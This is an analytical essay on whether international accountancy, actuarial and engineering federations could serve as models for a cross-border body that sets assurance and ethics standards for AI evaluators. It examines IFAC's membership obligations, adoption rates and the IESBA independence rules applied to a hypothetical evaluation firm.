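# Cross-border professional bodies as a model for international AI assurance standards

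## What is a cross-border professional body, and why compare AI evaluators with one?

A cross-border professional body is an international association whose members are national professional bodies. It tries to give practitioners in every country the same ethical standards and a comparable level of skill. Accountants, actuaries and engineers all have one. An accountant in Osaka, for instance, belongs to the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The institute belongs to the accountants' international federation and reports to it on the institute's rules for training and discipline. The people and firms who test AI systems have no equivalent so far.

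AI evaluators may need something like a cross-border professional body because AI systems are used across borders, while the means of checking them mostly stay within one country. Suppose a hospital in Portugal wants to summarise patient records with a model that a California company sells in forty countries. The hospital cannot easily find out how often the model leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, because it lacks the specialists and has no access to the model's inner workings. So it relies on an evaluator, a person or firm that tests the system and reports the findings. But the hospital cannot judge whether the evaluator chose sensible tests or reported everything they found. An investor who buys shares in a foreign company has much the same problem with the auditor who signed its accounts.

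Even governments find evaluators hard to judge. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market for AI assurance at 524 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024. (Assurance means checking a claim about a system or organisation and reporting the result to people who rely on it.) The same document called the quality of what those companies sell "currently unclear". Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but officials found it hard to determine their value, and no certifier approved by the UK's national accreditor issues any of them. If the British government cannot tell good British evaluators from bad ones, a foreign buyer such as a hospital in Portugal probably cannot either.

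### The three parties, and who pays

Accountants have long studied this relation, and their terms also fit AI evaluation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules for use worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The standard distinguishes a responsible party, who answers for what is being examined, a practitioner, who examines it, and the intended users of the practitioner's report. In the example, these are the developer, the evaluator and the hospital.

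All three have to be present. According to *The five elements*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, an engagement counts as assurance only if the report has at least one intended user other than the responsible party. That rules out a good deal of AI testing. A firm that attacks a model for a month and reports only to the developer has given advice, which may be very good, but the hospital is no better informed.

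A user also needs to know how much assurance the report offers, since the IAASB allows two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only whether she found anything that suggests a material misstatement. A hospital manager who skims the cover page could easily confuse the two.

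The board calls whoever hires the practitioner the engaging party. This need not be the party under examination. ICAEW describes engagements in which the users hire the practitioner. That would be awkward to arrange for AI, because the hospital is one customer among thousands, and each would rather another paid. The developer has the money and the model, but it also has a commercial reason to want a favourable report.

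The conflict of interest arises because the developer pays the evaluator, chooses her and decides whether to hire her again. The hospital suffers the consequences of a lenient report but has no say in either decision. An evaluator who interprets borderline results favourably will tend to keep her clients, so the conflict matters even if nobody lies. The developer also controls access to evidence. British assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to get the information they need, partly because their clients worry about commercial secrets. Some evaluators also sell advice to the companies they assess, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats as a serious conflict of interest. That argument is from principle, and how much fees influence AI evaluators' findings remains an open empirical question.

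People use "third party" in two senses. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines a third party as an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being assessed. An evaluator paid by the developer can meet this definition, but a consultant under the developer's control cannot. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reserves the term for assessors with no contract with the organisation they assess. It counts an evaluator hired by the developer as a second party, a term ISO and IEC use for a customer or regulator who does the checking. A developer can therefore announce a "third-party evaluation" that meets one definition and not the other, so the reader has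 to ask who paid for it.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, licensing

These five words often appear as if they were interchangeable. They describe different acts, and the Portuguese hospital would learn something different from each.

An **evaluation** measures something. For example, an evaluator might give a model a thousand patient records to summarize and find that twenty of the summaries omit an allergy. A hospital could not tell from this result whether twenty is acceptable. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is testing, which means determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure.

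An **audit** checks compliance with a requirement set before the auditor starts. For example, a standard might require developers of medical software to test for omissions before every release and hold back any version that fails more than ten times in a thousand. The auditor would then gather evidence and assess how far the developer has complied. Much of what is called AI auditing falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems rather than single components, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and assessment of system-level risks. Most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents specified no auditor role. The review concluded that these audits look more like evaluations. However, about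 two-thirds of them were concepts or proposals, so the finding is better evidence about the research literature than about what commercial auditors do.

**Certification** is a formal statement by an independent assessor that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. A certificate is easy to misread without checking which of these it covers. Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers the company's policies and processes for identifying and reducing risk. A hospital can learn from it that an outside body examined those processes and found that they met the standard, but not whether the company's AI handles patients' allergies correctly. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee, as ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation.

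In **accreditation**, an accreditor examines a certifier and states that it is competent and impartial. UKAS, the British national accreditor, describes certification bodies as "the checkers" and its own job as checking them. BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced that the American accreditor ANAB had approved it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, as the British and Dutch accreditors already had. The UK government appoints UKAS by regulation and says it recognises no other accreditor for organisations operating in the country. According to ISO, accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers, and a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

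Writers on AI often use "accreditation" and "certification" differently from ISO. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an "accreditation" programme for auditors of the most advanced models, consisting mainly of credentials that show what an individual knows. ISO would call this certification of persons. Engineers use "accreditation" for the approval of university degrees.

**Licensing** differs from the other four because the law bars any person or firm without a licence from doing the work. The UK government lists teaching, dentistry and law among the regulated professions, in which an authority assesses each person against professional standards and registers those who pass. A certificate helps the hospital choose between evaluators, but it doesn't stop unqualified ones from offering their services, as a licence would. Britain has no licence for AI evaluators, and in September 2025 ministers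 thought it might be premature to create a regulated industry body straight away.

### The layers of a profession, and where the law sits

An established profession has four layers. The lowest two are the practitioner, who does the work and puts her judgement into the report, and the firm, which signs the contract, trains her and decides how much time she gets. Professional rules bind both, since a careful person can work in a careless firm. The IAASB's assurance standard requires the team to follow an ethics code at least as demanding as the international one for accountants, and the firm to be subject to rules on quality control. Practitioners who are not accountants may also use the standard if they meet equivalent requirements, so in principle an AI evaluator could already work under it.

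The third layer is the national body, the association or regulator that admits and disciplines practitioners in one country. The fourth is the federation, whose members are the national bodies.

Legal power sits at the national level, and the professional association often holds only part of it. According to IFAC's *Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 1-7 (Revised)* (2026), the membership rules of the accountants' federation, a national body's mandate comes either from legislation or from a general consensus in the country. In some areas it may have no mandate, because the government or a regulator does the job. IFAC's *International Standards* (2024) shows how the work divides in practice:

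| National accountancy body's authority, end of 2023 | Direct | Shared | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and disciplining accountants | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| Inspecting the quality of firms' work | 14% | 41% | 44% |

IFAC has even less power. It says it can suspend or remove a national body that neglects its obligations without a satisfactory explanation, but it has no comparable power over individual accountants. If an auditor signs accounts she knows to be false and her national institute does nothing, IFAC can eventually expel the institute, but the auditor can keep working until someone in her own country stops her.

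AI evaluators have the bottom two layers, with thousands of people doing the work in hundreds of firms, but the national layer barely exists. In 2025 the UK government promised to bring together a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills the work requires, and only later certify or register individuals. This makes the accountants' model hard to copy, because their federation brought together institutes that were already running, and a federation of AI evaluators founded now would have hardly any national bodies to admit.

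### Three federations

Sixty-three bodies from 51 countries founded the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) at a congress in Munich on 7 October 1977. According to IFAC's *Who We Are*, its first work programme included the basic principles for a code of ethics and the requirements for an accountant's education. By March 2026 it represented over 188 organisations in more than 140 jurisdictions (IFAC, *Private Equity Investment in Accountancy*, 2026). IFAC is the main model here because, among these professions, auditing company accounts is the closest to evaluating an AI developer for the benefit of outsiders.

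The International Actuarial Association (IAA) does the same job for actuaries, who calculate the risks behind insurance policies and pensions. It is smaller, and its *Classes of Membership* lists 74 full and 23 associate member associations, which together have over 85,000 actuaries in more than 115 countries. An association with only five members, living at three different addresses, can become a full member if it has existed for three years, has a code of conduct and a formal discipline process, and follows the IAA's education syllabus. A young profession such as AI evaluation might find this combination of a low size requirement and stricter rules attractive.

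Engineers took another route, starting with the Washington Accord of 1989, which the International Engineering Alliance's *Washington Accord* describes as an agreement between the bodies that accredit engineering degrees. Organisations from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it first. According to *The Washington Accord*, a guide from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, a graduate of an accredited programme in one signatory's country has the same rights to registration or licensing in another's as that country's own graduates. Further agreements followed, some on degrees and some on the competence of working engineers. In 2007 the participants decided to fund a shared secretariat and formed the International Engineering Alliance. The Alliance's *Our history* says it now runs three education accords and four competence agreements, with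 members from 41 jurisdictions in 29 countries. It is looser than IFAC, closer to a set of agreements between professional bodies than to a federation with a rulebook, and that may suit AI evaluation, which has yet to agree on its rules.

Could a structure like this certify AI evaluators? Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen practitioners and experts, who broadly wanted some form of certification or accreditation but disagreed about who should provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an oversight body with standards that several governments endorse, and suggests letting those governments appoint and remove members of its board. A purely professional federation gives governments no such power. Whether AI evaluators need that addition depends on what the enforcement failures of existing federations show. Accountants have had an international federation for almost fifty years, yet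 national governments still took over much of the policing of auditors. If the federation's weak hold over individual practitioners helps to explain that, AI evaluators who copied its structure would have the same weakness.

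## How does the accountants' federation get countries to adopt common rules?

The accountants' federation, IFAC, relies on its members, the national accountancy bodies, which must work to get the international rules into force at home as a condition of membership. Often, though, the power to do that lies with a ministry or regulator that does not belong to IFAC. The federation is not backed by a treaty and has no contract with any government. As IFAC noted in 2019, no international law obliges a country to use common auditing or ethics rules.

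The federation sets out its membership conditions in seven Statements of Membership Obligations. IFAC (2026) announced the current version on 31 March 2026, and it took effect the next day.

### What the seven obligations cover

| Obligation | What the national body must work towards | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality reviews of audit firms | IFAC |
| 2 | Common education standards for accountants | IFAC |
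| 3 | Common auditing and assurance standards | IAASB |
| 4 | A common code of ethics | International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants |
| 5 | Common accounting standards for governments | International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board |
| 6 | A system for investigating and disciplining accountants | IFAC |
| 7 | Common reporting standards for listed companies, banks and insurers | International Accounting Standards Board and International Sustainability Standards Board |

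Obligations 3, 4, 5 and 7 cover standards set by separate boards. Each is about a page long and requires the national body to take action to get the latest version of the board's standards adopted and implemented. The ethics obligation adds that national bodies should not apply anything less strict than the international code. Obligation 2 sets the same requirement for education standards, which IFAC issues itself. For inspection and discipline, IFAC sets out whole systems, in 74 and 49 numbered paragraphs respectively.

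Because the obligation refers to the "latest" standards, a board's revisions become part of it without any vote by IFAC. For example, according to IFAC's *Key Revisions to the Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 2026* (2026), the IAASB's recent standard for checking companies' sustainability reports falls under obligation 3, although the text of that obligation does not mention the standard.

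The parts that IFAC writes itself change more slowly. In December 2020 the IAASB published new standards on how audit firms should manage the quality of their work, and they took effect two years later. They differed so much from the old ones that obligation 1 needed an update (IFAC, 2025). IFAC presses countries to keep up with new standards, but its own update came into force in April 2026, more than five years after the IAASB published these.

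IFAC separates adoption from implementation. Adoption means deciding that an international standard suits the country and giving it force there, for example through a law or a change to the national rulebook. Implementation means getting people to use the standard by telling accountants about it, training them and writing guidance. A parliament could adopt the auditing standards with one sentence in a companies act, and auditors might still need years to learn them.

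### What a body owes when it lacks the power

National bodies have different powers in their own countries, so IFAC adjusts a body's duty in each of the seven areas according to whether it has direct, shared or no responsibility there.

Suppose the ethics board tightens its rule on gifts from audit clients. A national body with direct responsibility for ethics must put the new rule into its own code. It can depart from an IFAC requirement only in exceptional circumstances, if it judges that the public interest calls for it, and it must explain why. Where a regulator writes the ethics rules and the national body has no say, the body must use its "best endeavors", which means urging the regulator to adopt the new rule and helping where it can, perhaps by translating the text. Where the body writes the rules for accountants employed by businesses and a regulator writes those for auditors, the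 body must change its own part and lobby for the rest.

A body has used its best endeavors if it "could not reasonably do more". So if the regulator in the second country hears the national body's case and does nothing, the body has still met its obligation. It can remain in good standing with IFAC while auditors in that country accept any gifts they like.

IFAC could hardly require its members to get common standards adopted, because it would have to expel most of them for something their parliaments decided. At the end of 2023, according to IFAC, national bodies had no authority over auditing standards in 54% of cases, over company accounting standards in 78%, and over government accounting standards in 94%. The drawback of not requiring adoption is that an outsider can learn rather little about a country's rules from its body's membership.

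The national body has to show that it has done all it could, but how much credit it then gets is less clear. FAR, the Swedish accountancy institute, complained in the consultation on the new text that it could not tell how much best endeavors counted beside IFAC's other criteria. The final version still lists best endeavors next to other factors, such as which parts of the profession a body represents, and gives no weights. IFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) simply advises bodies whose regulator holds the power to keep using their best endeavors.

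A federation of AI evaluators would need the same allowance, and probably a larger one, because its members would start with little or no legal power.

### Following one national body through the programme

IFAC checks on its members through the Member Compliance Program, which began in 2004 by surveying how each country regulated accountants. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Jamaica is a good example because its early answers and latest ratings are both public. It has belonged to IFAC since 1977 and shares much of its authority with a state regulator, the Public Accountancy Board.

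**Self-assessment.** In 2005 IFAC began asking each member to report on its own compliance with each obligation. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Jamaica's *Response to the IFAC Part 2, SMO Self-Assessment Questionnaire* (2006) is 66 pages long. The first question is whether accountants who audit listed companies must undergo quality reviews. The institute answered that it looked through companies' published accounts every year and told the auditors if it found problems, but that it did "not have a full quality assurance program". It was still considering several options and was in talks with the regulator.

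Since late 2007, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) has required its members to turn the gaps they report into an action plan, agree to a timetable, and show progress against it. In 2007 the Jamaican institute, the regulator and the Caribbean regional institute hired the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a British body, to help them set up inspections of audit firms. The inspections started in January 2012, more than five years after the institute had admitted the gap. IFAC's questionnaire may have sped things up, but it's hard to tell, because the institute was already negotiating with the regulator when it filled in the form.

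In 2014 IFAC's staff began writing a "dashboard report" on each member, which they update when the member submits a new action plan. Since 2016 IFAC has published the action plans online, with profiles drawn from the dashboard reports. The profiles rate each set of rules as adopted, partially adopted or not adopted in the country, and separately rate how well the national body is fulfilling its duty.

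IFAC's *Institute of Chartered Accountants of Jamaica* gives country ratings from November 2024, with six of seven areas rated as adopted. But in five of the seven, IFAC's staff attribute at least part of the evidence to the institute, with phrases such as "ICAJ reports". The quality review system is rated as adopted because, according to the institute, it matches IFAC's requirements. The staff also listed Jamaican statutes and outside publications, the most recent from 2016. The others were a 2013 business guide and World Bank reviews from 2003 and 2014.

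So most of what IFAC knows about Jamaica comes from the body it is assessing. This matters little for facts anyone can check, such as whether the Companies Act requires audits to follow the institute's standards. It matters more for whether the inspectors are any good, because the institute has an interest in the answer. Still, self-reports are not always flattering, as the institute's frankness in 2006 shows. IFAC does not guarantee that the plans or profiles are free of error.

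The ratings of the institute itself are harder to interpret. On its page, updated in April 2026, IFAC gives it the top mark, "Sustain", for all seven obligations, including government accounting, the one area where Jamaica has only partly adopted the international rules. The finance ministry decides whether to adopt those rules. In 2002 it announced that it intended to move the whole public sector to full accrual accounting, which records costs when the government incurs them rather than when it pays, but it gave no date. Central government began with the simpler cash version twenty years later. The institute earned its top mark by running seminars and workshops, lobbying the ministry and commenting on draft standards, which was about all it could do.

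According to IFAC's *Statements of Membership Obligations Fulfillment Status*, a body is marked "Sustain" if it keeps up well-established processes, or if it has no involvement in the area because of its mandate or the law. A body marked "Sustain" for discipline may therefore run a good discipline system or none. In 2025 IFAC proposed cutting its six marks to three, but the proposed top mark, "Fulfilled", would have kept both meanings.

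A member body that makes no progress against its plan risks suspension or removal, but it can keep its membership by satisfactorily explaining its difficulties. If the Jamaican institute were removed, it would lose its international recognition, but Jamaican auditors could still sign audit reports.

The programme seems better at showing national bodies what they lack and making them state their plans publicly than at catching those that misreport.

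### How many countries have adopted the rules

IFAC uses the country ratings to count adoption worldwide. The 2024 snapshot has data to the end of 2023, and the table compares it with the first count, from September 2019.

| Rules | Full adoption, 2019 | Full adoption, 2023 | Partial adoption, 2023 | National bodies with no authority, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing standards | 67% | 72% | 25% | 54% |
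| Company accounting standards | 62% | 57% | 40% | 78% |
| Quality reviews | 50% | 53% | 42% | 44% |
| Ethics code | 50% | 42% | 53% | 19% |
| Education standards | 19% | 38% | 60% | 12% |
| Discipline systems | 22% | 33% | 64% | 12% |
| Government accounting standards | 11% | 13% | 49% | 94% |

IFAC says that over 90% of its members' countries "use" the international auditing standards, company accounting standards and ethics code, but it counts partial adopters as users. Of the 137 countries it rated on the ethics code, 58 (42%) had adopted it fully, 73 partially and 6 not at all. The 131 full and partial adopters together make up 96%.

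Under IFAC's *Methodology for Assessing Adoption*, a country has partially adopted the ethics code if it applies the whole of an older edition, from 2018 or later, to all its professional accountants. It also counts if it applies the code to only some of them, such as auditors, or has adopted only some of the code's requirements, with no stated minimum. Over 90% of countries are reported to use the code, but in more than half of those an auditor may be working under an older or less complete version. An investor therefore can't assume that auditors in these countries all follow the same rules on independence.

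Full adoption of the ethics code fell between 2019 and 2023, but by less than IFAC's printed figures suggest. IFAC prints 50% for 2019, but its counts, 63 countries out of 130, work out at 48%. Its membership has also grown. In its *International Standards 2022 Global Adoption Status Snapshot* (2022), IFAC mentions five new jurisdictions by 2021 and warns that the totals are not the same. If the total had stayed at 130, the 58 adopters in 2023 would be 45%.

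The rise in adoption of the education standards, from 26 countries to 52, is partly due to better reporting. When IFAC reviewed the requirements one by one with its members in the Middle East and the Caribbean, it found that several countries had adopted more of the standards than their earlier reports showed.

IFAC's *Adoption Status*, a live map that dates each country separately, has no newer worldwide total. IFAC published a regional count for the Middle East and North Africa in 2025. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, Saudi Arabia was the only country in the region to have adopted all seven sets of rules.

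In its 2019 report, IFAC pointed to a "positive trend" in the use of standards where its members had at least some authority over them. That may hold between countries, but between the seven sets of rules the pattern is closer to the reverse. Auditing standards have the highest full adoption, although more than half of the national bodies have no say over them. Education and discipline, where nearly all the bodies have a say, are near the bottom. The tests for full adoption differ between areas, so I would not read much into the exact order, but a willing professional body with some power is clearly not enough for full adoption.

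Outside bodies also promote common rules. The European Union made the international accounting standards compulsory for the group accounts of its listed companies from 2005, so national institutes no longer had to argue for their use in those accounts. The World Bank often refers to IFAC's membership obligations when it reviews a country's accounting. Donors pay for some of the work. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, supported a French translation of the ethics code as part of a project to strengthen accountancy in Africa.

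IFAC's own success stories suggest that patient lobbying also matters. Chile had long based its auditing standards on American ones, since many American companies operate there. After several years of recommendations from IFAC, the Chilean accountants' body announced in 2023 that it would base them on the international standards starting in 2025. The country's financial regulator supported the change. However, IFAC chose this example itself, and it doesn't list the countries where years of recommendations had no effect.

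### Three routes into national law

A country that wants to use an international standard has to decide how to handle later changes to it. IFAC finds that national standard setters do this in three main ways.

The simplest method is automatic reference. The national rule requires auditors to follow the international standards as the board issues them, so a revision applies in the country as soon as it takes effect and, at least on paper, requires no domestic action.

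Under republication, the national rule also refers to the international standard, but a new version has no legal force until the authorities issue an official translation or text. This can leave a country with outdated rules. Companies in North Macedonia must follow the accounting standards that the finance ministry publishes in the official gazette, and for years the published version was a translation from 2009. Two national accountancy institutes lobbied for an update. In 2024 an IFAC representative met ministry officials, and soon afterwards the ministry signed the 2023 standards into law, with effect from January 2025.

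The third route is convergence, in which a country keeps its own standard and gradually removes the differences from the international one. Each time the international board changes its standard, the national standard setter has to compare the new text with its own and amend its own if it doesn't already cover the change.

| Route | Auditing standards | Ethics code |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reference | 47% | 26% |
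| Republication | 35% | 32% |
| Convergence | 18% | 43% |

Convergence is much more common for ethics than for auditing. IFAC had expected this in 2019, because national circumstances can affect ethical standards considerably. For example, a standard setter willing to import a method for sampling invoices may want to review a rule on gifts or family ties first.

### Why the ethics code lost ground

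The route helps to explain why full adoption of the ethics code fell while adoption of the auditing standards rose. IFAC rates a country as a full adopter only if it has adopted the complete edition in force at the time of the assessment. IFAC used the 2016 ethics code for its 2019 report and the 2022 code for the 2023 data. The ethics board restructured and revised the whole code in 2018 and kept amending it afterwards.

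If a country copied the 2018 code into its law word for word in 2019 and never updated it, IFAC would rate it a partial adopter by the end of 2023. Most of the countries that lost full-adopter status probably did so in this way. The number of full adopters fell from 63 to 58 and the number of partial adopters rose from 61 to 73, while the number of non-adopters stayed at six. So the drop mostly reflects countries falling behind on updates, and I see little evidence in it that any of them turned against the code.

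Translation adds to the delay. More than 120 of IFAC's member bodies work in countries where English is neither an official nor a business language. Until the French version of the 2022 code came out, the latest in French was from 2018, so it would have been hard for an institute in Burkina Faso to train its members on the newer rules.

Frequent revision can't be the whole explanation, though, because the auditing standards changed too. The quality management standards of December 2020 were a major rewrite, and IFAC included them in its 2023 assessment. Yet the number of countries fully adopting the auditing standards rose from 90 to 100. IFAC gives two reasons. Many countries refer to the auditing standards directly, so the new ones applied without a national comparison. The IAASB had also left two years between publication and the effective date, during which national bodies and their partners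 translated the standards into more than 20 languages. These figures don't show which reason mattered more.

IFAC has told the ethics board that the pace and volume of change are a serious burden for national standard setters and practitioners. IFAC represents the people who have to make the updates, so one would expect it to prefer fewer revisions, but its complaint is consistent with the numbers.

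The delay would be worse for AI evaluators. A four-year-old ethics code can still be mostly sensible, but a required test for a language model may be useless after one year, because newer models all pass it or developers have trained on the questions. A country that took the convergence route would be enforcing tests for models that nobody sells any more. Automatic reference would avoid this, but a government would have to accept in advance whatever a private board later writes, and national standard setters have been more willing to do that for auditing than for ethics. A federation of evaluators might do best to put its test methods in one document, which countries could adopt by automatic reference, and its ethical rules in another that it rarely revises.

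## How can one ethics code work across countries and professions?

A general method should be easier to use across countries than a long list of rules, because it needs fewer updates. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that contains both. The first volume of its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) is nearly 400 pages long. The code starts with five principles and a method for applying them, which every accountant must follow, whether she audits a bank or keeps a bakery's books. Detailed rules for particular jobs come next, and the strictest apply to audits of companies that matter to a lot of people.

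### Five principles and one method

The principles are short:

- Integrity: being straightforward and honest. An accountant must not knowingly put her name to a report that she believes is materially misleading.
- Objectivity: not letting bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence compromise her judgement. Undue reliance on technology counts as well.
- Professional competence and due care: keeping her knowledge up to date, working carefully, and telling clients about the limits of the work where that is appropriate.
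- Confidentiality: respecting what she learns through the job.
- Professional behaviour: obeying the law and doing nothing that might discredit the profession.

Hardly any of the accountants' code is specific to accounts, and an AI evaluator could adopt most of it word for word. Confidentiality would probably cause the most trouble. The code sets out what an accountant should do if she discovers that a client is breaking the law, but IESBA's *Technical Overview* (2025) explains that this procedure covers only illegal acts. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to look for security flaws in a model, and she notices that it also drops drug allergies from patient records. If no law forbids selling such a model, she owes the developer confidentiality and has no set procedure for warning hospitals that use it.

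The method has three steps. The accountant looks for threats to the principles, judges how serious each one is, and deals with any that is too serious. The code names five kinds of threat:

| Threat | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways her judgement |
| Self-review | She has to check her own or her firm's earlier work |
| Advocacy | She promotes the client's position until she loses her objectivity |
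| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes her too sympathetic |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters her from acting objectively |

A threat is at an acceptable level if a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the accountant still complies with the principles. This imaginary person need not be an accountant, but knows enough to judge and weighs every fact the accountant knew or should have known. If the threat is above that level, the accountant can remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or give up the job.

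For example, an auditor's brother may become the finance director of a company she audits. An informed outsider would doubt her objectivity, so the firm has to act. It can take her off the team, which ends the problem, or it can rearrange the work so that she handles nothing her brother is responsible for.

IESBA (2026) presents this flexibility as a strength, since a two-person practice and a global firm can follow the same principles with very different amounts of paperwork. The weak point is that the accountant has to imagine what the third party would think, and often has a financial interest in the answer. An honest accountant can get this wrong without noticing, especially with a large client. For the audits that matter most, the board has therefore replaced some of the judgement with outright bans.

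### The rules for audits of public interest entities

The code calls a company a public interest entity if its shares or other securities trade publicly, if one of its main functions is taking deposits or selling insurance to the public, or if national law or professional standards designate it as one. The company's auditors have to be independent in mind, meaning that nothing compromises their judgement, and in appearance, meaning that an informed outsider would have no good reason to think their judgement was compromised.

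An audit firm may not sell an audit client that is a public interest entity any service that might create a self-review threat. The threat arises when the results of the service could end up in the accounts, or in the controls behind them, and the audit team would then have to evaluate or rely on that work. Bookkeeping is always banned. IESBA (2024) lists valuations, internal audit, IT systems and legal advice among the services that are banned when they might create the threat. The ban applies however small the sums are. The firm may still advise on matters that come up during the audit. For a client that isn't a public interest entity, it may also do routine bookkeeping if it deals with any threat this creates.

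An audit firm, the members of the audit team and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client directly, or a material stake indirectly, for example through a fund they do not control. The ban also covers other partners in the lead partner's office. Both this ban and the ban on gifts worth more than a trivial amount apply to all audit clients.

Rotation rules let each key partner work on a client's audit for a total of seven years. After that, the lead partner must stay away for five years, the partner who reviews the audit's quality for three, and the others for two. The firm can keep the client, so it may audit the same company for decades under a succession of partners.

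An audit firm can lose a client if it depends too heavily on that client's fees. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) set the current limits, and the board's 2024 list repeats the 15% rule.

| Client | Share of the firm's total fees | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit client that is a public interest entity | Over 15% for two years in a row | Get an outside review before it signs the second year's opinion, if a review would reduce the threat enough; resign after the fifth year |
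| Any other audit client | Over 30% for five years in a row | Get an outside review of the fifth year's audit, on the same condition |
| Client for other assurance work | No fixed share | Judge the threat by the general method |

The limits concern how much one client pays. The board says that being paid by the client at all also creates a self-interest threat, but notes that users of accounts generally accept the practice. IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, told the board during the consultation that many people still challenge a model in which the audited company pays its auditor directly. It also doubted that the proposed wording would change behaviour much.

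### An AI evaluator under these rules

Suppose a firm that evaluates AI systems earns €4 million a year, €1 million of it from one developer. The developer also lets the firm use its models for free, and two of the firm's new employees worked for the developer until recently. The firm is about to report on the developer's latest model, and the Portuguese hospital will rely on the report.

The code binds accountants, so it would apply only if the firm adopted it voluntarily or a regulator imposed it. Even then, testing a model would come under the looser rules for assurance work other than audits of financial statements, such as reports on a company's internal controls or greenhouse gas emissions. IESBA justifies the looser rules by saying that the public interest in such work is typically lower. That's hard to believe about tests of a model that hospitals in forty countries use, though it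 may be true of many other reports.

Under the looser rules, the fees are allowed. The code's passages on heavy dependence on one client describe the threat it creates and suggest finding more clients, but they are guidance, not requirements. Under the audit rules, the result depends on who owns the developer. If its shares trade publicly, the firm is over the 15% limit, needs an outside review from the second year and has to resign after the fifth. If it is privately held and no law designates it as a public interest entity, the firm is under the limit, which is then 30% no matter how important the developer is to the public.

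To get below 15%, the firm would have to raise its income from other clients from €3 million to about €5.7 million, or cut its work for the developer almost by half. Both would be difficult in a young market with a few large developers. The code lets an audit firm stay beyond five years for a compelling public interest reason, such as a lack of other firms that could do the work. But a regulator or professional body has to agree, and AI evaluators in most countries have neither. Only an independent regulator can exempt firms with few qualified people from partner rotation, so that exemption is also unavailable to evaluators in those countries.

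Whether the free access is allowed depends on what the firm does with it. If its staff use the models to write code for other customers, the access is probably a gift, and both sets of rules ban gifts of more than trivial value. A free subscription could therefore break rules that a million euros in fees would not. The firm can avoid this by paying the normal price, because buying technology from a client on ordinary commercial terms doesn't usually create a threat under the code.

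Evaluators need access to a model to test it, just as auditors need the ledgers, so this access is hardly a gift. But the most useful kinds, such as access to a version without safety filters, may have no normal price because the developer doesn't sell them. The developer can also withdraw them after a harsh report. The code's general method would class this as an intimidation threat, but the code has no specific rule for it, and its usual safeguards are of little help, since having a colleague review the work does not restore access. A code for AI evaluators would need its own rule, for instance that the contract must guarantee access until the report is out.

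Hiring the two former employees is allowed, but anyone who had significant influence over the thing being assessed during the period the report covers must stay off the team. If one of them worked in the developer's sales office, she can probably take part, but if the other trained the model, he should not. However, the rule assumes that the report covers an accounting year. If he left in January and the report covers the model as released in March, the rule does not exclude him, although he made many of the choices that the team is now testing. The code would treat this as a self-review threat and allow him on the team with a safeguard, such as a review by someone else. A stricter rule for AI would exclude anyone who had significant influence over the model, regardless of when they left.

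His shares are a clearer case. If he or his wife still owns any in the developer, he has to stay off the team unless they sell them. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so in practice he may have to stay off. The ban doesn't cover shares in a rival developer, which would give him a reason to write a harsh report. Those would fall only under the code's general provisions on conflicts of interest.

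Under the accountants' looser rules, the firm could go ahead if it paid for its everyday use of the models, kept the engineer off the team and decided for itself that it could manage its dependence on the developer. If the firm were an auditor and the developer a listed company, the firm would have five years to find other clients.

### Taking the code outside the profession

IESBA has already written ethics rules for people who are not accountants. Companies increasingly publish sustainability reports, for example on their carbon emissions, and those who check them include engineers and certification companies as well as auditors. Securities regulators and others asked for common standards that all of these groups could use. The IAASB responded with ISSA 5000, a standard on how to do the work, and IESBA responded with the International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA),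 which it approved in December 2024, according to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025).

The board copied the five principles, the method and the audit independence rules, with a few exceptions, into a separate part of the code, so an engineer can find everything in one place. It then rewrote the examples. The part on pressure, for instance, mentions clients who want to change the scope of the work to make their sustainability record look better. The strict independence rules are meant to be equivalent to those for audits, and they apply to firms of any background. The same approach would be a good way to draft a code for AI evaluators. It also shows that the board does not always put non-financial work under the looser rules.

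The standards are weaker for non-accountants than they look. The strict independence rules apply only to reports that follow a general-purpose reporting framework and are either required by law or published to help investors and others make decisions. For other sustainability work, accountants must follow looser independence rules, but IESBA only encourages everyone else to follow them. If a retailer privately asks for a check on one supplier's emissions figures, the standards require whoever does the check to be independent of the supplier if they are an accountant, but not if they are an environmental consultant.

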